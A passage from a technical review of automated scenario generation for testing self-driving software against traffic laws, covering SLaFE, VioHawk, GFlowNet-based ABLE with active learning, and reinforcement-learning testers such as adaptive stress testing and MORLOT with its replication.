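To check this step, two researchers agreed on the correct items for ten laws. The full sequence of prompts got all ten right, whereas a single prompt on the legal text got seven, though ten laws is a small test. Ten people with a background in computer science also rated the descriptions from the first stage, and gave lower marks to the states of the road users. Where a law left those states open, the model filled them in from context and sometimes added irrelevant road users or wrong states. Such a mistake could make every later mutation steer the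 ego vehicle towards the wrong place.

SLaFE also uses the five items to build its own initial scenarios. It chooses a start and a destination so that the route passes through the place where the violation would occur, and adds the pedestrians or stationary vehicles that the law requires. If the law specifies a traffic light colour, SLaFE uses it. Otherwise, the lights follow a normal cycle for laws about crossing an intersection and stay green for laws about parking.

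Like VioHawk, SLaFE looks for the part of the surroundings with the most safe road, here on a three-by-three grid, and puts traffic there. It also checks whether other road users block the ego vehicle's way to the trigger region. If they do, it alters their behaviour so that the ego vehicle can get in, for example by changing the speed of a vehicle inside the region.

Opening forbidden road can raise the score more than blocking safe road. In the last row of the invented example, 20 m² of the 80 m² drivable area is hazardous. Blocking another 20 m² of safe road would raise the score to 20/60, or 0.33. If a vehicle beyond the double line moved away and opened 20 m² of forbidden road, the score would rise to 40/100, or 0.40. It is hard to judge how accurately SLaFE measures these areas, because Liu and colleagues cite a paper on medical image segmentation as the source of their method, apparently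 by mistake.

The third change is to share seeds between similar laws. SLaFE groups laws whose scenarios have similar features, such as the rules against parking near crosswalks, traffic lights and stop signs. It keeps a separate store of scenarios for each law, but also scores every new scenario under the other laws in the group. If a scenario does well under another law, SLaFE moves it into that law's store, along with the mutation that produced it. A run that failed to make the car stop near a traffic light may be a good starting point for making it stop near a crosswalk.

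Liu and colleagues tested SLaFE with and without sharing. With sharing, it triggered violations of all ten laws, averaging 5.5 simulations per law. Without sharing, it triggered violations of nine and averaged 11.7 simulations. It failed on the law against driving over a crosswalk when another vehicle has stopped behind the crosswalk. They report that the search got stuck because it never produced the necessary interaction between the vehicles. The full version succeeded by using scenarios from the traffic-light laws that already contained the right conditions. The version without sharing still had guided mutation, so guidance alone does not prevent a search from stalling.

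### Gradients, distances and hand-made seeds

The line between a score and guidance is less clear for some other methods, such as those that use the score's gradient. For each adjustable number in a scenario, the gradient gives how quickly the score would change if that number increased slightly. A gradient counts as guidance, even though it comes from the score, because a search can use it to work out what to change and in which direction.

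The gradient is hard to get because a simulator that runs Apollo returns a trace, with no formula for how the trace depends on the scenario. The search would have to estimate the gradient by changing each parameter slightly and running the simulation again. The largest situation Zhong and colleagues tested has 47 parameters, so finding the direction from a single seed would take 47 extra runs, or about half an hour. The result may hold only for very small changes. In their example with the hidden pedestrian, making the leading car 1 m/s faster or slower prevented the collision. On a flat landscape, the gradient is zero and gives no direction. A gradient also can't add a vehicle to the scenario, whereas VioHawk can.

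Another approach is to optimise the drivable area itself. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Collision Avoidance of Road Vehicles*, Althoff and Lutz (2018) used reachability analysis to measure how much room a car has to avoid a collision, and optimisation to create situations with little room. VioHawk also reduces the car's room, but leaves the illegal part open. An optimiser provides guidance in the sense used here if it calculates which way to move each vehicle, but it is a search guided by a score if it tries variations and keeps those with less room.

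Distance can also serve as either a score or guidance. *AV-FUZZER* (2020) describes a genetic algorithm that alters the manoeuvres of other road users to minimise the ego vehicle's "safety potential" along its projected path. This quantity is a score because it ranks scenarios by danger, and the algorithm finds by trial which alterations reduce it. But a distance between two particular vehicles also identifies which vehicle to move, so adding the rule "move the nearest vehicle closer" turns the measurement into guidance.

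That rule is sensible for finding collisions, but it can be wrong for finding traffic-law violations. If the violation is crossing a double yellow line, for example, a vehicle that moves closer in the oncoming lane gives the ego vehicle a reason to stay on its own side, which makes the violation less likely. Guidance always targets a particular violation, and the same rule may make other violations harder to produce.

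A handmade seed doesn't fit the definition, because it contains no rule about what to change next, but it can help the search in much the same way. A tester who starts with a slow car ahead of the ego vehicle on a road with a double yellow line has already chosen conditions that a random search would have to find by chance.

VioHawk depends on such preparation more than the name of its method suggests. None of its five operators changes a traffic light or makes a pedestrian cross. If the hazardous area stays empty throughout the run, every frame scores zero, so no frame is more critical than the others, and the seed-selection formula gives that scenario no chance of being chosen. The initial scenario therefore has to supply the conditions that make the law apply. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each of the 42 searches started from a scenario with the necessary road, the ego vehicle, and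 the fewest other road users that satisfied the law's conditions. They describe these scenarios as not meticulously crafted, and gave the same ones to every tool, so the comparison measures how well each tool continued from there.

Trained generators are the hardest to classify. A model that builds a scenario step by step chooses concrete changes, such as which vehicle to add and how fast it drives. But it learned to make these choices from the scores of earlier runs, whereas VioHawk derives its choice from the map and a single recorded run. A trained generator can choose useful changes only if its training included enough runs with different scores for it to learn which changes helped.

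## Generators built on GFlowNets and active learning

ABLE, the successor to LawBreaker, replaces random mutation with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet. *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method with drug design in mind. Laboratories test molecules in batches, and they learn little from a batch of near-copies of one good molecule. Testers of driving software have a similar problem, since twenty variations of one violation usually point to one fault.

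### Building a scenario one choice at a time

Suppose a generator only has to place one car ahead of the ego vehicle on the road with the double yellow line. It chooses the car's speed and then its starting distance, so it can build four scenarios. The rewards below are invented.

| Speed of the car ahead | Starting distance | Reward | Share of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 20 m | 6 | 60% |
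| 5 m/s | 60 m | 2 | 20% |
| 15 m/s | 20 m | 1 | 10% |
| 15 m/s | 60 m | 1 | 10% |

A GFlowNet treats the choices as a network of pipes. The total reward, here 10 units, flows in at the empty scenario, and each finished scenario drains an amount equal to its reward. The flow into every partly built scenario must equal the flow out. The two scenarios with a slow car have rewards of 6 and 2, so 8 units flow through the choice "5 m/s" and the other 2 through "15 m/s".

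The generator makes each choice with a probability equal to that choice's share of the flow. It picks 5 m/s 80% of the time and then 20 metres 6/8, or 75%, of the time. It therefore builds the top scenario in 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of cases, which equals that scenario's share of the total reward. Bengio and colleagues proved that whenever the flows balance everywhere, the probability of each object equals its reward divided by the sum of all rewards. The flows also show which next choice leads to more reward.

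A generator can often reach the same scenario through different sequences of choices. For example, it can add three different vehicles in six orders. If it treated each order as a separate outcome, it would produce the three-vehicle scenario six times as often as a one-vehicle scenario of equal reward. A GFlowNet avoids this error by adding up the flow along all paths to a scenario.

### Trajectory balance

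With four scenarios, anyone can work out the flows by hand. Ten attributes with ten values each already give ten billion scenarios, so a neural network has to estimate the flows from a sample. Bengio and colleagues trained theirs by comparing the inflow and outflow of each state along a sampled path. A surprising reward at the end of the path first corrects the flow just before it, and only later updates carry the correction back to the early choices. *Trajectory balance* (2022) identifies this slow passing back of credit as a weakness on long sequences, and proposes a loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) that checks a whole path at once:

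loss = ( log [ *Z* · *P*(s₁|s₀) ⋯ *P*(sₙ|sₙ₋₁) ] − log [ *R*(x) · *B*(s₀|s₁) ⋯ *B*(sₙ₋₁|sₙ) ] )²

- s₀ is the empty scenario, s₁ to sₙ₋₁ are the partly built ones along the path, and sₙ is the finished scenario x.
- *Z* is the network's estimate of the total reward of all scenarios.
- *P*(sₜ|sₜ₋₁) is the forward probability, with which the generator chooses the next step.
- *R*(x) is the reward of the finished scenario.
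- *B*(sₜ₋₁|sₜ) is the backward probability, which divides the flow into a state among the different steps that could have led there. If only one path leads to each state, every *B* equals 1.

The first bracket is the flow the generator currently sends down this path, and the second is the flow the reward requires. When the two are equal on every path, the loss is zero and the generator samples in proportion to reward.

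In the example above, each scenario has only one path, so *B* drops out. Suppose the network has the right total, *Z* = 10, but still makes each choice by a coin toss. It then sends 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 units towards the scenario whose reward is 6, and the loss is (ln 2.5 − ln 6)², or about 0.77. A training step on this path reduces the loss by making both choices more likely and raising *Z* somewhat, so it corrects the early choice of a slow car immediately.

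According to Bengio and colleagues, the training paths can come from any source, not just the generator itself, as long as they cover all the paths that the correct generator would take. Covering them all is hard when the paths that matter are rare. The loss compares flows only on the paths visited in training, so it can be zero on all of them while the generator is badly wrong about the rest.

### Proportional sampling against a single best answer

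An optimiser given the four scenarios would always return the one with reward 6. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to do the same, because a generator maximises its average reward by putting all its probability on the best sequence of actions. A tester may still want to simulate the scenario with reward 2, because it might expose another fault or the rewards might be inaccurate.

A tester who wants fewer mediocre scenarios can raise all rewards to a power before training. Squaring the four rewards gives 36, 4, 1 and 1, which increases the best scenario's share from 60% to 86%. Higher powers make the GFlowNet behave more like an optimiser.

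Bengio and colleagues compared a GFlowNet with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on the task of assembling molecules from building blocks, in a space of up to 10¹⁶ states. The reward was a neural network's prediction of how strongly each molecule would bind to a certain protein. Of the 300,000 molecules in the network's training data, 233 had a score above 8. In its best run, the GFlowNet found 2,339 such molecules, and only 39 of them were in the training data. Its thousand best molecules were also more varied than PPO's, with an average similarity of 0.44 against 0.62.

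Another test used a small artificial grid with 4,096 cells and 16 reward peaks. The GFlowNet found all the peaks sooner than either PPO or a sampler that moves around the grid in small random steps. It remained fast when the reward between the peaks was cut from 0.1 to 0.001. But the peaks are not very rare, since random guessing would hit one about once in 256 tries.

A GFlowNet can find uncommon high-reward objects when the reward takes little compute to calculate. The molecule experiment allowed up to a million molecules per generator because the neural network could score each one with very little compute. If each reward required a 40-second driving simulation, a million would take one simulator about 15 months.

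### Surrogates and active learning

The neural network that scored the molecules is a surrogate, a learned model that stands in for something slower. In driving, a surrogate predicts a scenario's score without running the simulator. It learns from scenarios the simulator has already run, and its predictions can be far off for scenarios unlike those.

Active learning uses the surrogate to decide which simulations to run next, and then uses their results to improve the surrogate. Combined with a GFlowNet, the cycle goes like this:

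1. Simulate an initial set of scenarios and train the surrogate on their scores.
2. Train the GFlowNet with the surrogate's predictions as rewards, which requires no simulation.
3. Draw a batch of scenarios from the GFlowNet and simulate them.
4. Add the results to the training data, retrain the surrogate and go back to step 2.

Bengio and colleagues tested active learning with a GFlowNet on molecules, using a docking program in place of the simulator. They began with 2,000 molecules and added 200 in each round. The GFlowNet found better molecules than random selection or MARS, a tool that improves molecules by small random edits. At 40 seconds per run, a driving simulator would need 22 hours to produce the initial 2,000 examples alone, and LawBreaker's entire search had only 420 runs. A surrogate for driving will usually have to be trained on much less data.

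The cycle corrects the surrogate's overestimates of danger much faster than its underestimates. If the surrogate rates a harmless scenario too highly, the GFlowNet soon proposes it, the simulation returns a low score, and retraining removes the error. But the GFlowNet rarely proposes a dangerous scenario that the surrogate rates too low, so that error can persist indefinitely.

### Rewarding disagreement

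One way around this is to reward scenarios whose outcome is uncertain. Zhang, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Why Pool When You Can Flow?*, did so for drug screening, with a tool named BALD-GFlowNet. BALD stands for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement. It uses many versions of the surrogate that all fit the data, and measures how much a new result would reduce the disagreement among them:

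BALD score = *H*(average prediction) − average of *H*(each prediction)

*H* is entropy, which here measures how uncertain the answer to a yes-or-no question is. It is 1 for a fifty-fifty chance and falls to 0 as the answer becomes certain. The score behaves as follows when two versions of a surrogate predict the chance of a traffic violation.

| Prediction A | Prediction B | *H* of the average | Average *H* | BALD score |
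|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the top row, one of the versions must be badly wrong, and a simulation would help show which. In the middle row, both versions predict a 50% chance of a violation, which is correct if the driving system errs half the time in that situation. Another simulation would improve the surrogate little, although a tester looking for violations would still run it. In the bottom row, both versions predict almost no chance of a violation, and the score is zero whether or not they are right.

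BALD normally requires the surrogate to score every candidate in a library, which is slow when the library has billions of molecules. BALD-GFlowNet instead trains a GFlowNet to build molecules in proportion to their BALD score multiplied by several measures of how plausible the molecule is as a drug. Zhang, Pandey and colleagues evaluated the surrogate by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high only if the surrogate finds most of the strongly binding molecules and wrongly flags few others. With BALD-GFlowNet, the surrogate reached an F1 of 0.30 after about 1.74 million predictions, compared with 0.32 after 12.2 million for the exhaustive version of BALD.

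This saving would matter less in driving tests because it consists of surrogate predictions, which take little compute compared with a simulation. BALD-GFlowNet also needed 14 rounds of new labels to reach its peak, compared with seven for exhaustive BALD. If the rounds were of equal size, a driving version would need twice as many simulations for a slightly worse surrogate. Zhang, Pandey and colleagues warn that a poor surrogate produces misleading rewards and can keep the GFlowNet away from informative regions.

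### How ABLE applies this to traffic laws

In *Testing automated driving systems by breaking many laws efficiently*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) present ABLE, a tool built to make driving systems break as many different traffic laws as possible. They count 81 ways to violate the 13 testable articles in China's traffic laws and 43 ways to violate the 16 in Singapore's. They argue that earlier tools produced too little variety to reach many of these violations.

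To use a GFlowNet, a tester has to turn a scenario into a sequence of actions, each of which sets one detail, such as the weather, the ego vehicle's destination, or the speed of a scripted vehicle. GFlowNets usually choose each action from a finite list, which may omit a value that a violation requires. If the listed speeds are 2, 4, 6 m/s and so on, the generator can never produce the hidden-pedestrian collision that Zhong and colleagues found at 3 m/s. A finer list makes the violation possible but multiplies the number of scenarios to search.

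ABLE derives its testing objectives from robustness, which measures how close a run came to breaking a rule. Robustness can be negative, but a GFlowNet's rewards must be positive, so robustness has to be converted. A common way to do this is with an exponential, such as *R* = e^(robustness/10). The speeding run that scored −20 would then have a reward of 0.14, and a run that scored −2 would have 0.82. The divisor can be chosen freely, and changing it from 10 to 5 squares both rewards, giving 0.02 and 0.67.

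The conversion can't restore information that robustness leaves out. In the earlier example with a speed and a gap, a surrogate could not learn from the score that closing the gap brought the scenario closer to a violation.

ABLE updates its objectives as laws are broken, which matters even more for proportional sampling than for LawBreaker's search. Suppose 500 of 10,000 possible scenarios break an easy law and one breaks a rare law, all with reward 1, while the other 9,499 have a reward of 0.01. The generator draws the rare one only about once in 600 samples because the easy violations take up most of the flow. If the tester removes the easy law from the reward once ABLE has broken it, the rewards of those 500 scenarios drop to 0.01 and the rare one comes up about once in 100 samples. However, the GFlowNet then needs further training because its flows no longer balance under the new rewards.

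ABLE adds active learning to this, using simulation results to keep improving the generator's estimate of which scenarios are worth trying. *ROMAN* (2026), which presents another tool for generating traffic-law violations, describes ABLE as sampling scenarios in proportion to their likelihood of causing a violation, although robustness, like VioHawk's score, is not a probability.

In its developers' tests, ABLE broke 17% more laws than the best earlier tool on Apollo 6.0 and 25% more on Apollo 7.0. Most of the additional laws were hard to violate. The earlier tool was probably LawBreaker, whose first author, Yang Sun, also worked on ABLE. LawBreaker reached about 16 to 25 of its 82 targets in its own tests, so an increase of 17% to 25% would add about three to six. This is a real gain, but ABLE still misses most of the 81 Chinese violations, some of which may be impossible on the maps or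 with the driving system used.

The figures also can't show which part of ABLE helped. LawBreaker already dropped targets it had hit, so the main differences are the GFlowNet and the active learning, and ABLE introduced both at once. The figures don't contradict the claim by Li and colleagues that ABLE stalls close to rare violations, because a tool can find violations of more laws in total and still miss the particular ones used in a rival tool's evaluation.

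### Two obstacles in one example

A GFlowNet with a surrogate can miss a rare violation for two reasons. The rewards of many dull scenarios may add up to so much that the GFlowNet rarely samples the violation, which one could call dilution. Or the surrogate may mistakenly rate the violation as low as everything else.

Suppose the generator can build 10,000 scenarios. One causes the violation and has a reward of 1, and the other 9,999 each have a reward of 0.01. Suppose also that the GFlowNet has learned to sample scenarios exactly in proportion to the reward the surrogate predicts.

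| Surrogate's prediction for the violation | Rewards used as | Chance per draw | Chance in 200 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | predicted | 1% | 86% |
| 1 (right) | squared | 50% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 (wrong) | predicted | 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.01 (wrong) | squared | 0.01% | 2% |

In the top row, the dull scenarios have a combined reward of about 100, so the violation gets only about 1/101 of the draws even though the surrogate rates it a hundred times higher than any other scenario. Squaring the rewards fixes this dilution easily, because it reduces the dull scenarios' combined reward to about 1, equal to the violation's. With a blind spot, all 10,000 predictions are equal and stay equal when raised to any power, so the GFlowNet samples uniformly at random even after a lot of training.

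Near misses can make the violation easier to find. Suppose 100 of the dull scenarios are near misses with a true reward of 0.1. After simulating a few of them, the surrogate might learn what they have in common and predict 0.1 for all of them, and also for the violation, which resembles them. With squared rewards, the chance of drawing the violation is then 1 in 200, fifty times better than random. The surrogate's predictions help before any violation has been simulated, but only because the true reward rises as scenarios get closer to the violation and the surrogate has learned that pattern.

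Active learning helps when the surrogate is measurably uncertain about the scenarios it gets wrong. For example, if different versions of the surrogate make different predictions for scenarios with a slow car and a double yellow line, those scenarios have a high BALD score, the GFlowNet generates them, and a few simulations show which predictions are correct.

It doesn't help when all the versions agree on a wrong prediction, which can easily happen because they learn from the same few hundred runs. If no run in the data ever gave the ego vehicle a reason to change lanes, every version may predict that the double line is irrelevant.

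A flat reward is a separate problem that even a perfectly calibrated surrogate would not solve. If the surrogate's uncertainty is correctly equal across all untested scenarios, it gives no basis for choosing among them, and simulating an uneventful scenario rules out only that scenario. After 200 runs, the generator has checked 2% of the 10,000 scenarios, the same share as random testing without repeats.

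Violations are even harder to find when the driving system errs only sometimes. If the right scenario leads to a violation one time in ten, its first simulation will most likely show none. With a flat score, the surrogate would then learn to predict a low value for that scenario, and the GFlowNet would generate it less often.

### Keeping a GFlowNet from settling too early

GFlowNet researchers have studied the same difficulty in general form. The experiments below do not involve driving, but they show what happens when high rewards are rare and how much different remedies help.

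*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) gives a simple example. A generator walks along a chain of 100 states and decides at each one whether to stop or go on. Stopping at either end earns a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else earns 1. A correct GFlowNet would stop at each end about a third of the time. But a generator that trains only on its own walks fails to learn this within a reasonable number of iterations. If it initially stops half the time at every state, the chance that a given walk reaches the far end is about 1 in 10³⁰. The generator quickly finds the reward at the start of the chain, which makes it even less likely to go on.

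Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reward Composition for Conditional GFlowNets*, measured the problem more systematically. They used strings of eight letters from a four-letter alphabet. There are only 65,536 such strings, so a computer can list them all and check exactly which ones the generator has missed. In their hardest setting, 92% of the strings are "dead", meaning that they all have the same tiny reward. They trained five versions of the same GFlowNet, which differed only in where half of each training batch came from. Two versions filled that half with strings the generator does not usually produce, two reused strings it had already visited, and in the plain version the generator produced the whole batch.

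| Source of half the training strings | Share of high-reward regions found |
|---|---|
| Random strings from the whole space | 99.8% |
| A "teacher" model that looks for strings the generator handles badly | 98.7% |
| Visited strings, with preference for high rewards | 38.5% |
| Visited strings, contrasting good ones with bad ones | 35.2% |
| The generator alone | 17.4% |

When high rewards were more common, all five versions found essentially every region, so the source matters only when high rewards are rare. In three other settings with rare rewards but far fewer dead strings, the two outside sources again found almost all the regions, while reusing visited strings found 51% to 76% of them, no better than the generator alone.

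Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner traced the worst failures to the trajectory-balance loss, which can be zero even when the generator builds only low-reward scenarios. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, suppose the generator builds the same low-reward scenario every time and estimates the total reward as *Z* = 0.01. The flow down that path is 0.01 × 1, which equals the scenario's reward of 0.01, so the loss is zero. The true total is about 101, but the generator's own samples contain no evidence of the error. Reusing old samples doesn't help either if their rewards are all equally low. A single high-reward sample would make the loss positive, because no *Z* near 0.01 could match its reward.

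Their results also show that a good average can hide missed regions. In the hardest setting, the version that reused high-reward strings came closest to the correct probabilities overall, with an error of 0.29 out of a maximum of 2, but it missed most of the good regions. The version with random strings had an error of 0.51 but found nearly all of them, so a tester looking for violations should prefer it.

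Making a few of the generator's choices at random does little to fix this. Bengio and colleagues did so for 5% of choices during training. Suppose a violation requires three particular choices, each from ten options, and the generator has learned never to make them. Each then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5%, and all three occur together in about one scenario in 8 million. An untrained generator that chose everything at random would produce all three in one scenario in 1,000.

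Recent methods therefore steer the exploration. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* adds a second GFlowNet that searches for paths where the first has a high loss. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Avoid What You Know*, also add a second GFlowNet, but train it to find high rewards in regions that the first explores too little. They argue that earlier curiosity-based methods waste samples on regions the generator already handles well. *Partial GFlowNet* (2026) reports that GFlowNets get stuck in low-reward areas of very large spaces, so it searches overlapping parts of the space one at a time, because good objects are less sparse within each part.

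Dall'Antonia, Csillag and Mesquita (2026), in *Rethinking GFlowNet Training*, found that the choice of gradient can also discourage exploration. A generator can reduce its average loss by correcting its flows or by avoiding the regions where its flows are wrong. Standard training ignores how an update changes which regions the generator visits, so it uses only the correction. The full gradient also includes the avoidance. Their method reverses this effect, so that the generator moves towards its errors. It needs no second model, and they report that it learns faster than existing methods on standard benchmarks.

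*Planning-Augmented Sampling with Early Guidance for High-Reward Discovery* (2025) makes the criticism closest to that of Li and colleagues. It argues that existing exploration methods help little early in training, when the generator has found no high rewards to learn from. Methods that favour promising choices work well only once the estimates of those choices have stabilised.

All these remedies need rewards for the new objects they visit, and in the benchmarks a reward takes almost no time to compute. Ribeiro dos Santos and Pöhner normally trained for 4,000 steps with hundreds of strings per step, so random strings could cover most of a space of 65,536. A driving search with 200 simulations can't explore in this way. It can use the surrogate to score millions of new scenarios instead, but then it will miss the violations that the surrogate fails to predict. The search needs a few well-chosen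 simulations of scenarios that the generator rarely produces, which could come from a tester's handmade seed or a rule like VioHawk's.

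## Reinforcement-learning generators and the problem of sparse reward

A fuzzer or a GFlowNet usually fixes the scenario before the run starts. A reinforcement-learning generator can control the other road users during the run and respond to what the ego vehicle does. Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, describe a sequence that such a generator might learn. The generator makes it rain, thickens the fog and speeds up the car in front, so the ego vehicle detects no obstacle ahead and accelerates. Then the car in front brakes abruptly. Their scenarios can contain up to 2,500 small changes, and they doubt a surrogate could predict the outcome of such a long sequence.

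### The tester as an agent

The learning part of the generator is called the agent. At each time step it receives the state of the simulation, such as the positions and speeds of all vehicles, and chooses an action, such as slowing a scripted vehicle. The simulator moves forward one step, the driving system responds, and the agent receives a reward.

The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is usually one run, from the start to a violation or a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less:

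return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Training changes the policy so that the average return goes up.

A tester could give a reward of 1 when the ego vehicle touches the double yellow line and 0 at every other step. This reward is sparse because almost every action gets 0. It matches the tester's goal exactly, but it gives the agent very little to learn from.

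### Why learning may never start

Policy-gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, make the actions of a good episode more likely. In the simplest version, the update after each episode is

change in policy = learning rate × return × direction that makes the chosen actions more likely

An episode with a return of zero does not change the policy, so an agent that gets zero in a thousand episodes without a violation still has the policy it started with. Many versions first subtract the average return from each return, so a thousand equal returns of −1 also leave the policy unchanged.

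Q-learning, an older method, has the same difficulty. It keeps a table with an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future return for each action *a* in each state *s*. When an action leads to the state *s*′ and a reward *r*, the algorithm corrects the entry with a learning rate α:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ]

The maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in the new state. If the table starts at zero and every reward is zero, every entry stays at zero.

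Suppose a violation takes ten steps, the agent has five possible actions at each step, and only one sequence works. A random agent hits that sequence once in 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 episodes on average. At 40 seconds each, that many episodes would take one simulator about 12 years. If the tester instead rewards every correct step, and the agent repeats the correct steps it has already found, it needs about five tries to find each new one. All ten steps then take about 50 tries, or just over half an hour.

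Both figures are extreme. In real traffic, several sequences usually lead to the same violation, and a real agent adjusts its policy gradually, so it needs more than 50 tries. A tester who knew the ten correct steps could script them. In practice the tester doesn't know them and has to reward something that only correlates with progress.

### When an intermediate reward misleads

Adding such rewards is called reward shaping. Ding and colleagues name distance and time to collision as the natural measures of danger. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by their closing speed.

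Suppose the agent controls a car just ahead of the ego vehicle. The tester gives it a reward of 1/gap at each step, with the gap in metres, plus 20 for a crash, which ends the episode. Staying two metres ahead for 100 steps earns 100 × 0.5 = 50. Braking into a crash at the tenth step earns about 25. An agent that maximises this reward will stay close and avoid the crash.

A reward based on time to collision would remove this incentive, because a gap that stays at two metres is not closing. A much larger reward for a crash would also help, but only after the agent has caused one.

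A reward can also produce many crashes that are of little use to testers. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024) argue in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* that agents rewarded only for danger cause odd collisions, such as two cars hitting each other rear to rear. They trained a model of human driving on recorded traffic and used it to add a reward for natural behaviour. They report a 44% gain in efficiency over their baseline.

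### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely way a system can fail. The agent receives a penalty at every step, which is larger for more unusual actions. It also receives a very large penalty if the episode ends without a failure. The best policy therefore causes a failure through the least unusual sequence of actions that can produce one.

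Until the agent finds its first failure, these penalties can hinder the search more than a constant reward would. Every episode ends with the same large penalty, so total rewards differ only by how unusual the actions were, and the agent learns to behave normally. But a mature driving system fails only after a series of unlikely events, so the training moves the agent away from failures.

Testers usually deal with sparse reward by adding a domain heuristic, such as a smaller penalty when the car ends up closer to the pedestrian. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, tested what happens without one. In their simulation, a car approaches a crosswalk at 25 mph while a pedestrian crosses. A simple formula sets the car's acceleration, and the car receives noisy measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. At each step, the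 agent sets six numbers that control the pedestrian's acceleration and the measurement errors.

They compared three searches:

- Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network as the policy. They used PPO, the policy-gradient algorithm that Bengio and colleagues compared with GFlowNets.
- Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible action sequences. It explores promising branches more often, but still tries those it has rarely visited.
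- Go-Explore keeps a pool of points that earlier episodes reached. It picks one, repeats the recorded actions to get back there, and continues with random actions. It prefers points that it has seldom visited or that have a high estimated value.

Go-Explore's developers designed it for problems like the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has to complete several unrewarded tasks before reaching the next level. The agent can start from a stored point, so it doesn't have to rediscover the whole sequence by chance.

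| Crossing | Distance in the reward | Pedestrian's start | Steps | Searches that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | 4 m from the car's lane centre | 50 | All three |
| Medium | No | 6 m | 50 | Tree search and Go-Explore |
| Hard | No | 6 m | 100 | Go-Explore |

With the heuristic, deep reinforcement learning did best and found the most likely failures, but it found none without the heuristic. However, the easy crossing also had a closer pedestrian, and ordinary movements from that position led to a crash, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the heuristic. The effect of the number of time steps is clearer, since the medium and hard crossings differ only in how finely they divide the same five seconds.

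Koren and Kochenderfer then added a second phase of training, which found failures that were more likely to occur for all three searches. The agent first started from the last step of a known failure, and the starting point moved back towards the beginning in stages. An agent that starts one step before a crash receives its reward almost at once, so the reward is no longer sparse in practice.

Go-Explore had no measure of danger and no rule for which of the six numbers to change, but it depended on a simulator that always gives the same result for the same actions. Runs of full driving software often differ, so replaying the recorded actions might not lead back to the same point. Go-Explore also had many more tries than a three-hour search with Apollo would allow. Its batch size was 500, which comes to at least 500 hard crossings even if it counts single time steps.

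### MORLOT and its replication

Ul Haq and colleagues' tool, MORLOT, searches for violations of several requirements at once. They tested it on TransFuser, an end-to-end driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The ego vehicle drove along a straight road, a left turn or a right turn, with one scripted vehicle ahead and one pedestrian. It was supposed to:

- keep its lane
- avoid hitting the other vehicle
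- avoid hitting the pedestrian
- avoid hitting fixed objects such as traffic signs
- reach its destination in time
- obey the traffic lights

The agent had 17 actions, such as changing the other vehicle's throttle by 0.1 or making the fog slightly thicker. For the first five requirements, it received a reward of 1/distance to the violation at each step and 1,000,000 for the violation itself. For the traffic lights, the reward was sparse because CARLA gave no measure of how close the ego vehicle came to running a red light.

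MORLOT keeps a separate Q-learning table for each requirement. At each step it selects the requirement, among those not yet violated, whose most recent reward is highest, and uses that requirement's table to choose an action. This seems a sensible way to divide a limited budget, since a high reward should mean that a violation is near.

In ten four-hour runs on each road, MORLOT made the ego vehicle hit the other vehicle in every run on the straight road and the left turn, and in two runs on the right turn. Random testing never caused this collision. On the right turn, MORLOT also caused a traffic-light violation in seven runs, while random testing caused none.

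Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment with 20 runs per method on each road and noticed that the published code counted collisions differently for the two methods. It used the simulator's collision sensors for MORLOT, but by default it used only measured distances for the random baseline. In many collisions the measured distance stayed just above zero, so the code missed them. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

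| Road | MORLOT | Random, with sensors | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

With the same sensors, MORLOT and random testing did not differ significantly in how many requirements they caused the system under test to violate, or in how quickly they did so. On the right turn, random testing produced an average of 1.20 traffic-rule violations per run and MORLOT produced 1.25. On the other two roads, random testing produced none, and MORLOT produced one violation in 20 runs on each road.

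### Why MORLOT learned so little

Giamattei and colleagues traced the poor result to the way MORLOT stores states and chooses among rewards. Ul Haq and colleagues describe a state with rounded speeds and positions on a coarse grid, but the code joined 19 continuous values into one string and treated two states as different if any digit differed. The table therefore gained a new row at almost every step. A Q-learning agent can use an entry only when it returns to the same state, and this agent hardly ever did.

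Two of the rewards also guided the search poorly. The reward for missing the destination depended on how far the ego vehicle still had to go, which the agent's actions barely changed. The graded reward for approaching fixed objects was high, averaging 6.8 per step, although no run of MORLOT or random testing produced a collision with one. Once MORLOT had violated the easiest requirements, it therefore spent much of the remaining time on the table for fixed objects.

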